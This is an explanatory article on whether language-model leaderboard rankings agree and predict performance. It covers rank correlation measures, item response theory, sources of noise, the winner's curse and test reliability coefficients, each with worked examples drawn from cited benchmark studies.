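# Do language-model leaderboards agree, and do their rankings predict performance on new questions?

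## What does a leaderboard rank, and how is agreement between rankings measured?

A language-model leaderboard is a published list that ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Truong and Koyejo (2025) note in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook on testing AI systems, that people use leaderboard rankings in marketing, policy debates and decisions about which system to deploy, often relying on them more than the scores justify. The textbook's data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for openly downloadable models, cover 4,416 models and 21,176 items.

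Anyone who picks a model from such a list assumes that the models would rank in much the same order next week, on another test, and on work that nobody has yet given them. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and checking them requires a measure of how similar two rankings are.

### From answers to an order

Every leaderboard starts from a table with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell records how that model did on that item. Truong and Koyejo call this table the response matrix. In the simplest case, a cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of a row is then the model's accuracy, and sorting the models by accuracy gives the ranking.

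| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Model Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Y and Z tie for second place although they have no correct answer in common, and the ranking doesn't show this. It also omits the size of the gaps between scores, so a second-place model could be one point behind the leader or twenty.

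In real matrices, a cell can hold an average of several answers or be empty. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new mathematics competitions soon after they take place. It averages four answers per problem from each model, so a competition of 30 problems yields 120 answers and scores move in steps of 0.83 percentage points. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has 72 models and 1,055 problems, but Truong and Koyejo found only 88.8% of its cells filled, because older models took earlier and shorter versions. The row averages therefore cover different questions for different models, and a model can rank higher because its questions were easier.

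Scores and ranks need separate treatment because one can change without the other. If every model lost exactly ten points, for example, the order would stay the same. Balunovic and colleagues report results for twelve models on four competitions from 2025. All twelve scored lower on CMIMC, a competition run at Carnegie Mellon University, than on AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, two of them by more than 20 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first on both.

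### The main benchmarks

Studies of reasoning and mathematics often use the same seven benchmarks. The easiest is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic, and 1,000 of them are set aside for testing. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of high-school competition problems. AIME has two exams a year with 15 problems each. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, explains that a program can grade AIME by exact match because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, supplies 30 problems each February. OlympiadBench consists of olympiad-level mathematics and physics problems from past competitions.

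The other two mostly test knowledge and reasoning outside pure mathematics. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions across 14 subjects. GPQA has a few hundred graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard even for a person with a search engine.

One problem is worth 3.3 points on a 30-problem competition but less than a hundredth of a point on MMLU-Pro, so size alone makes these tests behave differently. Difficulty also matters. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated, meaning that leading models answered nearly every question correctly, which leaves little room to tell those models apart.

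### Kendall's tau

Take two rankings of the same *n* models, with no ties. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways to pick a pair of models. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs, Kendall's tau is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

It equals 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated.

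Suppose one benchmark ranks five models in the order A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them A, C, B, E, D. Of the ten pairs of models, the two rankings order eight the same way and two differently (B and C, and D and E), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

Most readers will find the share of pairs ordered alike easier to picture than tau itself. Without ties every pair is either concordant or discordant, so *D* is simply the total minus *C*, and substituting this into the formula gives

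$$\text{share of pairs ordered alike} = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) use this share directly in *Signal and Noise* and call it decision accuracy. In the example, it is 80%. A tau of 0.52 means that two rankings order 76% of pairs alike, and a tau of 0.76 means 88%. Among 20 models, which make 190 pairs, about 46 pairs conflict in the first case and 23 in the second. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half their pairs by chance, so 76% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

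### Spearman's rho, and what both measures miss

Spearman's rho compares positions instead of pairs. If *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings, then, again without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the example, A keeps its place and each of the other four models moves by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Tau for the same two orders is 0.6, so a rho from one study can't be compared directly with a tau from another.

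Because rho squares each model's change in rank, a model that moves a long way has a large effect on it. For example, if one leaderboard ranks five models A B C D E and another ranks them B C D E A, the leader drops to last place. If the second ranking is C B A E D instead, no model moves more than two places. Both comparisons have four discordant pairs, so tau is 0.2 in each, but rho is 0 when the leader drops to last and 0.5 when the moves are smaller.

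Neither formula gives extra weight to the top of the list, where most readers look. In *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, Vigna (2014) ranked about four million Wikipedia pages by several measures of importance. Ranking by number of incoming links and ranking by Google's PageRank put nearly the same pages at the top, but tau between the two rankings was only 0.75 because the order of the obscure pages was largely noise. Among pages with one or two incoming links, tau fell to 0.31.

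On a leaderboard, the greater risk is usually that a high tau hides disagreement about which model is best. With 20 models, swapping first and second place lowers tau by about 0.01, exactly as much as swapping the last two, so two benchmarks can have different top models and still have a tau of 0.99. Vigna also mentions a rule of thumb that treats rankings as equivalent above 0.9, where 95% of pairs are in the same order, and as considerably different below 0.8, where 90% are. These thresholds are conventions, and whether 90% is good enough depends on what the ranking is for.

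### Tied scores

Short tests produce ties, and a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. If tau's denominator still counts such pairs, the coefficient shrinks towards zero, and even a ranking compared with itself falls short of 1. The usual repair is tau-b, which the statistics library SciPy computes by default:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T)(C + D + U)}}$$

Here *T* is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and *U* is the number tied only in the second. The formula leaves out pairs tied in both. The denominator is the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in the two rankings. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022), a paper on medical prediction, warns that the result has no easy interpretation in words. The conversion to a share of pairs is exact only when there are no ties. For rho, tied models each get the average of the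 places they occupy, and rho is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of places.

The five models with the best average in MathArena's 2025 results show the calculation at work:

| Model | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| Grok 4 | 90.8 | 92.5 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.7 | 90.0 |

GPT-5 ranks first of the five models on AIME and last on HMMT, so it forms a discordant pair with each of the other four. Of the ten pairs, two are concordant, six are discordant, one is tied on AIME and one is tied on HMMT. Tau-b is therefore −4/√(9 × 9), or −0.44, so the two rankings are closer to opposite than to identical.

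The result changes when all twelve models are included. There are 47 concordant and 16 discordant pairs, with two ties on AIME and one on HMMT, so tau-b is 31/√(65 × 64), or 0.48. The results differ because the other seven models have lower averages, and a strong model tends to beat a much weaker one on both competitions. The top five are within six answers of each other out of 120 on AIME and within five on HMMT.

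### Four questions about one ranking

What a tau is evidence for depends on which two rankings it compares. If both come from running the same benchmark on the same models, it reflects reliability, the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when repeated with other runs or comparable items. Truong and Koyejo imagine a colleague who repeats a reasoning test a day later, with a slightly different prompt and a new random seed, and gets a different order among the top models, although the models have not changed. In the AIME scores above, Grok 4 leads GPT OSS 120B by a single answer in 120, so a swap between them would not be surprising. Several coefficients summarise reliability, but a high value only rules out random error. The scores can still be consistently wrong, like the readings of a thermometer that is always two degrees too high.

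Ranking consistency is the extent to which two benchmarks put the same models in the same order. Zhipu's GLM 4.5, for example, came second of twelve models on AIME but eighth on HMMT. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because two unreliable rankings are unlikely to match closely even when the tests require the same skill. If the disagreement persists after many repeats, the tests measure different things, and both rankings may be right.

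A harder test of a ranking is whether it predicts results that were not used to produce it, which is called predictive validity. Heineman and colleagues took small models, each trained on one of 25 collections of text, and ranked them on a benchmark. They then checked how often that order matched the order of larger models trained on the same collections. A developer who can trust the forecast can find the best data without training 25 large models. High agreement between two existing leaderboards would not have shown that such forecasts are reliable, since both leaderboards rank models that people have already tested.

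Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark measures the ability that people say it measures. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a coding benchmark that has excellent reliability but takes its items from a popular tutorial site. The highest-scoring models are those that had the site in their training data. Their scores reflect memory more than skill because of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A second benchmark drawn from the same site would probably rank the models similarly, so consistent rankings do not rule out contamination.

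Psychologists and educational testers distinguish further kinds of evidence for validity. Content validity is how well a test covers what it is meant to measure. A "reasoning" test made up only of arithmetic, for example, leaves out most reasoning. Criterion validity is how well scores match an outside standard, which can be something available now, such as human preferences between models' answers, or a future result, in which case it is called predictive validity. They judge construct validity by patterns of agreement between tests. If GSM8K and MATH both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and GSM8K should agree less closely with a test of common sense.

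How much evidence is needed depends on the claim. Showing that model A answered more of a set of 500 questions correctly than model B takes little beyond honest scoring. Showing that model A reasons better than model B takes much more evidence, and the same 500 answers may not be enough.

### A statistical model of single answers

Accuracy gives every item the same weight, whether it separates strong models from weak ones or not. Item response theory (IRT), which grew out of educational testing, instead estimates properties of the items along with the abilities of the models. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model *i* answers item *j* correctly is

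$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Theta (θ) is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The remaining parameter, *a*, is the item's discrimination. The larger *a* is, the more steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

Two models with abilities 0.5 and −0.5 answer an item of difficulty 0. If its discrimination is 2, the exponents are −1 and 1, and the models' chances of success are 73% and 27%. If its discrimination is only 0.5, the chances are 56% and 44%, so a result on this item is much weaker evidence of which model is better. If the discrimination is 2 but the difficulty is −3, the item is very easy for both models. Their chances are 99.9% and 99.3%, and on a thousand such items the better model would lead by about six correct answers.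 A test made of such items is saturated, because the same difference in ability produces almost no difference in score.

The formula also has two variants in the literature. The Rasch model gives all questions the same discrimination. The three-parameter version adds a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for guessing, about 25% on a question with four options.

Ranking models by estimated ability can produce a different order from ranking them by accuracy. For example, suppose a test has three items with discriminations 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Model A solves only the first item, and model B solves only the other two. B has higher accuracy (67% against 33%), but the two-parameter model weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination. A's weighted total is therefore 2 and B's is 1, so A receives the higher ability estimate. The Rasch model would rank A and B by their number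 of correct answers, provided that both took the same items.

Since the formula handles difficulty separately, it can also put models that answered different items on one scale, as long as the sets of items overlap enough and the formula fits the data. This would help with an incomplete matrix like LiveCodeBench's. The formula may fit poorly because it gives each model a single ability, and so treats the opposite answer patterns of Y and Z in the small table above as luck. Luck is a poor explanation if those patterns recur over hundreds of items. Multidimensional versions of IRT can account for such patterns by allowing each model several abilities.

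## How much of a ranking on one benchmark is due to chance?

A ranking on one benchmark can change for two reasons that have nothing to do with which model is better. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that solves a problem today may fail it tomorrow. This is run noise. The benchmark's authors could also have written other, equally suitable questions, which would have favoured different models. This is question noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity. If *p* is a model's chance of solving a particular question, then

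$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{question noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{run noise}}$$

Here Var(*p*) is the variance of *p* across questions, and E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across them.

Suppose one model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, while another always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Both average 50%, with a total variance of 0.25 per question. When the test is repeated on the same questions, the first model's score changes from run to run, while the second model's score stays the same and so looks perfectly precise. But the second model's score would still vary across new sets of 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and repeating the test on the same questions can't reveal that variation.

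Question noise matters only when a score is meant to generalize beyond the questions on the test. If a driving theory test has a published list of questions, a learner only needs to know those. But a mathematics benchmark is supposed to represent mathematics problems in general. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Competition problems aren't actually chosen at random, but without some such assumption, a score is evidence only about the questions in the benchmark.

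### A ten-point gap on 30 questions

Suppose model A's true accuracy is 80%, model B's is 70%, and each answers *n* questions once. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one) is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

With 30 questions, the standard error of the gap is 11.1 points, slightly more than the true gap of 10 points. The measured gap is roughly normally distributed around the true gap, so A leads unless chance moves the measured gap by more than 0.9 standard errors in B's favour. A therefore leads about 82% of the time if ties are split evenly between the two models. If ties are counted separately, A scores higher than B about 77% of the time, the same 8% of the time and lower 15% of the time.

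Independent errors would be surprising if both models took the same test, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Suppose instead that both models solve 65% of the questions, only A solves 15%, only B solves 5%, and neither solves the remaining 15%. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models on each question and computes the error from those differences:

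$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 + 0.05 - 0.10^2}{n}}$$

| Questions | Standard error, independent errors | A leads | Standard error, same questions | A leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.1 points | 82% | 8.0 points | 90% |
| 100 | 6.1 points | 95% | 4.4 points | 99% |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 99.99% | 1.9 points | over 99.99% |

Most leaderboards give every model the same questions, so the paired figures usually apply even if the leaderboard publishes a separate error bar for each model. Readers who check whether two bars overlap will miss some real differences. To make a paired comparison, they need each model's results on each question, which not every leaderboard releases.

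The gaps between models at the top of a list are usually much smaller than ten points. If A's true accuracy is 80%, B's is 78%, and one is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, B will score higher than A about one time in six, even on 500 questions. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a true gap of three points 80% of the time, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores and no variation between runs.

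### What repeated runs can fix

Averaging several runs reduces run noise but not question noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Averaging two answers per question then cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging four, the number MathArena uses, cuts it by half. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, however many answers are averaged. On 30 questions, the standard error of the model's score would fall from 9.1 points with one run to 6.5 with four, and it would never go below 5.3.

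Repeated runs help more when the aim is to compare two models. Wang measured question noise and run noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. Models with similar overall scores tend to do badly on the same questions, probably because they were trained on similar data, and this cancels much of the question noise. Run noise doesn't cancel, because it is independent for each model. For typical pairs on MATH-500, the standard error from questions is less than half the standard error from runs, so averaging over many runs can cut the total standard error by more than half.

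Wang calculates how large a lead on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must be before equally good models would produce it less than 5% of the time. With one answer per problem and no pairing, the lead must be 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Readers who see only the published scores can use Wang's rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. The rule fits the example above, where the standard errors of A's and B's scores on 30 questions are 7.3 and 8.4 points, and the paired standard error is 8.0.

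Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, mostly turns run noise into question noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found more run noise than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and the reverse at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. In Miller's extreme case, a temperature of zero turns every chance of success above one half into certain success and every other chance into certain failure. The question variance in the example with evenly spread chances then triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The scores become repeatable, but they are no better as estimates of how the model would do on other questions.

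All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may fail several questions at once. For Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for this dependence, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. The same problem arises when a benchmark contains several variants of one question.

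### Twenty models and eighty runs

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much random variation between runs changes a whole ranking. It tested 20 reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Each model ran 80 times on each of four 30-problem math competitions: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025 (the Brown University Math Olympiad). This produced 192,000 answers.

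Individual scores on AIME 2025 varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points for nearly every model. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss on its low reasoning setting, which scored from 27% to 80% on the same 30 problems, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points. If its answers had varied independently, the standard deviation could not have been above 9 points, so something probably raised or lowered the scores of whole runs.

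Hariri and colleagues ranked the models by average accuracy over all 80 runs, then by accuracy on each single run, and used tau-b to compare each single-run ranking with the 80-run ranking. On HMMT, the hardest of the four competitions, the average tau-b was 0.79. Ignoring ties, about 20 of the 190 pairs of models were in the wrong order. When they pooled the four competitions into one test of 120 problems, the average rose to 0.865, or about 13 wrong pairs. Smaller groups of models gave similar averages, but with five models the result depended much more on which five were included.

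Both rankings in each comparison use the same problems, so these figures measure only the noise between runs, not the noise from the choice of problems. The 80-run reference ranks the models precisely on those problems. A new HMMT with different problems could rank them differently even after 80 runs, and a single run on it would probably show agreement below 0.79 with the old reference.

Noise between runs changes the ranking less on GSM8K, an easier and much longer test. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models on it 20 times. In 9 of those runs, the order of the models differed from their order over all 20, but only three closely matched models ever changed places. This comparison also used the same questions in every run, and Gao and colleagues state that it does not extend to unseen ones.

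Because 80 runs take a lot of computation, Hariri and colleagues tested whether one additional answer could make a ranking based on a single run more stable. They generated this answer by greedy decoding, in which a model always takes the most probable next word, and used it as a prior, treating it as evidence collected before the sampled run. The table compares this method with ranking by accuracy alone.

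| Competition | Average accuracy | Tau-b between greedy ranking and 80-run ranking | Change in single-run tau-b with the prior | Reduction in its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62% | 0.739 | +0.020 | 42% |
| AIME 2025 | 53% | 0.660 | +0.008 | 17% |
| HMMT 2025 | 33% | 0.635 | −0.022 | 16% |
| BrUMO 2025 | 59% | 0.768 | +0.049 | 52% |

The prior based on greedy answers made single-run rankings more stable on all four competitions, perhaps partly because it doubles the number of answers. It made them more accurate on three, especially BrUMO, where the greedy ranking was closest to the reference, and less accurate on HMMT, where the two were furthest apart. Four competitions are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Phi-4-plus, for example, scored 53% on AIME 2024 with greedy decoding but averaged 75% with sampling. The prior lowers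 that model's position in every single-run ranking, so the rankings agree more with one another but share the same error. On the pooled test of 120 problems, the prior reduced agreement with the reference from 0.865 to 0.786. Hariri and colleagues recommend it only for very small numbers of runs, and only after a pilot test shows that greedy and sampled answers rank the models similarly.

### Does the ranking rule matter?

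Accuracy is one of many ways to rank models from a response matrix. Hariri and colleagues compared 72 methods, including voting rules that treat each question as a voter, several IRT models, and methods that treat each question as a match between two models. With all 80 runs, the choice of method made little difference. The average tau-b with the accuracy ranking was between 0.93 and 0.95, and between 19 and 34 of the other methods, depending on the competition, gave exactly the same ranking as accuracy. The Rasch model was always among them, as expected.

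A few methods agreed less with accuracy than the rest did. On AIME 2024, versions of minimax, a voting rule that ranks each model by its worst defeat, had a tau-b of only 0.68 with accuracy. On BrUMO, the lowest value was 0.79, for the three-parameter IRT model.

More data wouldn't necessarily bring such methods into line. The Bradley–Terry model, which many leaderboards use for head-to-head comparisons, gives each model a strength *s* and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability *s<sub>i</sub>*/(*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*). On a benchmark, a model "beats" another when it solves a question that the other fails. Hariri and colleagues constructed a case with three models and eight questions in which this gives a different winner from accuracy:

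| Number of questions | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct out of 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

P has the highest accuracy. It beats Q by three questions to two and R by six to two, while Q beats R by three to zero. Bradley–Terry ranks Q first, with best-fit strengths of about 4.5 for P, 4.6 for Q and 1 for R, because Q's unbeaten record against R outweighs its narrow loss to P. Repeating the same eight results a thousand times would not change either ranking, because the disagreement comes from two definitions of "better", not from noise.

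For the same reason, a stable ranking isn't always the one a reader wants. On the pooled test, a version of Nanson's rule, which eliminates weak candidates in rounds, gave single-run rankings that agreed best with its own 80-run ranking (0.892). They agreed less with the accuracy ranking (0.807).

Some ranking rules also make a model's place depend on which other models are on the list. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that combines 16 kinds of test, ranked models by how often each one beat the others. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found that removing a low-ranked model could change which one came first. Ranking by accuracy avoids this problem and is a sensible default for questions with right and wrong answers.

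### Rank intervals and tiers

A leaderboard can give each model a range of plausible places instead of a single one. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) does this by comparing each model with every other in a paired test. A model's best possible place is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. If 2 models in a list of 20 are significantly better than a given model and 12 are significantly worse, its range is third to eighth. With so many comparisons, some differences would look significant by chance, so each comparison has to meet a stricter standard than it would alone.

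The bootstrap is a common alternative. It draws questions at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and ranks the models on that draw. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much each model's rank varies. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were equally good. The bootstrap starts from the observed scores, so it treats a chance gap between two equally good models as real.

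Gao and colleagues' leaderboard is a diagram with an arrow from one model to another only where the evidence shows that the first is better, so some models remain unranked relative to each other. On GSM8K, two runs were enough to settle 41 of the 45 pairs. Organisers can also look at the results after every run and stop whenever they like without raising the chance of a false finding, which repeated looks would do with ordinary tests.

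Chance mostly affects the order of models in adjacent places. Perlitz and colleagues resampled HELM's questions and found that these models often swapped places, even with the full set of about 65,000 questions. With only a quarter of the questions, models two places apart swapped less than 5% of the time. The overall order was stable, although the top model varied between samples.

### Why the top score is too high

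If ten equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 75%, are tested on 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of 1.9 points. The luckiest model will come first. Its score will average about 78% if the models' errors are independent, or about 77% if the scores have a correlation of 0.5 because the models share the same tasks. On a new set of tasks, its expected score is 75%. This bias, called the winner's curse, comes from picking the highest score, since each model's score is unbiased before the ranking.

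Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much chance inflates the winner's score on 14 benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-engineering tasks from 12 code repositories. Their copy of its leaderboard contained 173 entries, each a model combined with the software that lets it work on code. They drew 5,000 random samples of 268 tasks, ranked all the entries on each sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They estimated the bias by averaging these differences and scaling the average down, because the full test has more tasks than each sample. They used samples of fewer than 500 tasks because the ordinary bootstrap, which would draw 500 each time, is unreliable when models are tied.

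Two entries, both using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high and adjust it to 78.3%. They lower the third-place score by less, from 78.8% to 78.2%. The order stays the same, but the lead shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1.

The places were also uncertain. The joint leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the entry in third place came first in 26.4%. For both leaders, the range covering 80% of the draws ran from first to sixth. Xu and colleagues formed tiers by going down the list and adding entries as long as the ranges of all the tier's members shared at least one place. The top tier contained 13 entries, whose ranges all included sixth place.

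The top tier has 13 entries at 80%, but it would have 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%. Draws of 268 tasks are also noisier than draws of 500, so they probably change the order of close competitors somewhat more than the full test would. Even so, a gap of 0.4 points is weak evidence that the first-place entry is the best. In 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated bias of 0.9 points.

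To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picked the winner on one half and scored that model on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The problem was worst on short tests. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has only 50 tasks, the estimated bias was 3.86 points and 19 of 81 models shared the top tier. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

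The analysis uses the published answers and doesn't rerun any model. With one answer per task, the differences between tasks include both ordinary run noise and question noise, and there is no way to separate the two from such data. The analysis would not detect a run that went wrong as a whole, as some of the gpt-oss runs apparently did.

### Signal relative to noise

An error of two points matters when models are one point apart but hardly matters when they are thirty apart. Heineman and colleagues compare the error with the gap between models using a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of computing, divided by the group's average score. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, divided by the average of those scores.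 If models on a benchmark range from 40% to 50% and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of one point across checkpoints, the ratio is about 10.

This noise comes from slight changes in the model between checkpoints while the questions stay the same, so it differs from both run noise and question noise. For one model with a billion parameters, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science test, varied over a range of 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues chose this measure because it takes little compute and closely tracks the variation between models trained from different random starting points.

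Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy when small models stood in for billion-parameter ones, so it accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well.

GSM8K's ratio was only 1.2, and models with 150 million parameters predicted the order of the larger ones 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Models this small solve so few of the problems that their accuracies are mostly luck. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which measures the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, even when it would not have produced that answer. This raised GSM8K's ratio to 7.0 and its decision accuracy to 77%. On MATH, the same change raised decision accuracy from 51% to 90%. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints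 helped less, raising decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of 30 benchmarks.

They also found that a shorter test can be better. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and the forerunner of MMLU-Pro, using only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full test. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. Half of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. The formulas that predict smaller errors from more questions assume that the added questions are as good as the old ones.

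## Which coefficients describe a benchmark's reliability?

Educational testers have long had to ask whether a different set of questions would have ranked the same pupils differently, and most reliability coefficients come from their work. Classical test theory, the oldest approach, splits each observed score into a true score, which is the average over endless repetitions of the measurement, and a random error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, reliability is the share of the variance between models that comes from their true scores:

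$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

In an example from Truong and Koyejo, models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The typical error in one score is then 5 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 1.6 points. The typical error in the difference between two models is about 2.2 points, so even with a reliability of 0.90, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

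### Splitting a test in half

Nobody can observe true scores, so reliability has to be estimated. One way is to divide the questions at random into two halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. The correlation *r* describes a test half as long as the real one, and a shorter test is noisier. The Spearman-Brown correction adjusts for this:

$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

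If the halves correlate at 0.6, the full test has a reliability of 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. A more general version predicts the reliability of a test *K* times as long:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

Tripling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.75 raises its reliability to 2.25/2.5, or 0.9. A 30-problem competition with that starting reliability would need 90 problems of similar quality to reach 0.9, and about 190 to reach 0.95.

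Question noise and ordinary run noise lower the correlation between the halves. A fault that affects a whole run does not lower it, because the fault shifts both of a model's half-scores in the same direction. The split-half method would therefore treat the score shifts in the unusual gpt-oss runs described earlier as differences in ability.

A single split can give unusually high or low agreement by chance, so researchers usually average several. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) split each of five benchmarks ten times and compared the rankings from the two halves. On all five, the halves agreed better when models were ranked by IRT ability than when they were ranked by accuracy.

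### Cronbach's alpha and KR-20

Cronbach's alpha is in effect an average over every possible split. For *M* items it is

$$\alpha = \frac{M}{M-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here σ<sub>*j*</sub>² is the variance of the models' scores on item *j*, and σ<sub>*X*</sub>² is the variance of their total scores. For right-or-wrong items, σ<sub>*j*</sub>² equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that solved the item. The coefficient is then called KR-20, after Kuder and Richardson.

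Suppose five models take four items. The best model solves all four, the next solves the first three, and so on down to a model that solves none. The items' variances are 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, which add up to 0.8. The totals run from 4 to 0 and have a variance of 2, so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 0.8/2), or 0.8. If success on one item were unrelated to success on another, the variance of the totals would be only 0.8 and alpha would be 0. Alpha can also be negative. It is −4 for the table of models X, Y and Z near the start, because Y and Z solved opposite items.

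Truong and Koyejo point out that a test made of a thousand copies of one easy question would have an extremely high alpha and almost no value. Alpha is more useful for finding bad items than for judging a whole test. If strong models tend to fail an item that weak models solve, the item lowers alpha, and it often has a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. The textbook describes a study of nine benchmarks in which up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious items were faulty.

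Alpha also does not measure how accurately the answers were marked. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed a KR-20 of 0.522 from the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was acting as a judge (a model that scores other models' answers). Error-free verdicts gave 0.523, so the low value came from the set of answers, not the judge.

### Correcting a correlation for measurement error

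Measurement error makes two benchmarks look less alike than the abilities they measure. If the errors on the two tests are independent, they don't change how much the two sets of scores vary together, but they increase how much each set varies on its own. A correlation divides the first quantity by the second, so it shrinks:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

The correction for attenuation estimates the correlation between two tests' true scores by removing the effect of measurement error. An observed correlation of 0.6 between tests with reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.8 implies a true-score correlation of 0.6/√(0.75 × 0.8), or about 0.77. Someone who repeats both tests should still expect an observed correlation of 0.6.

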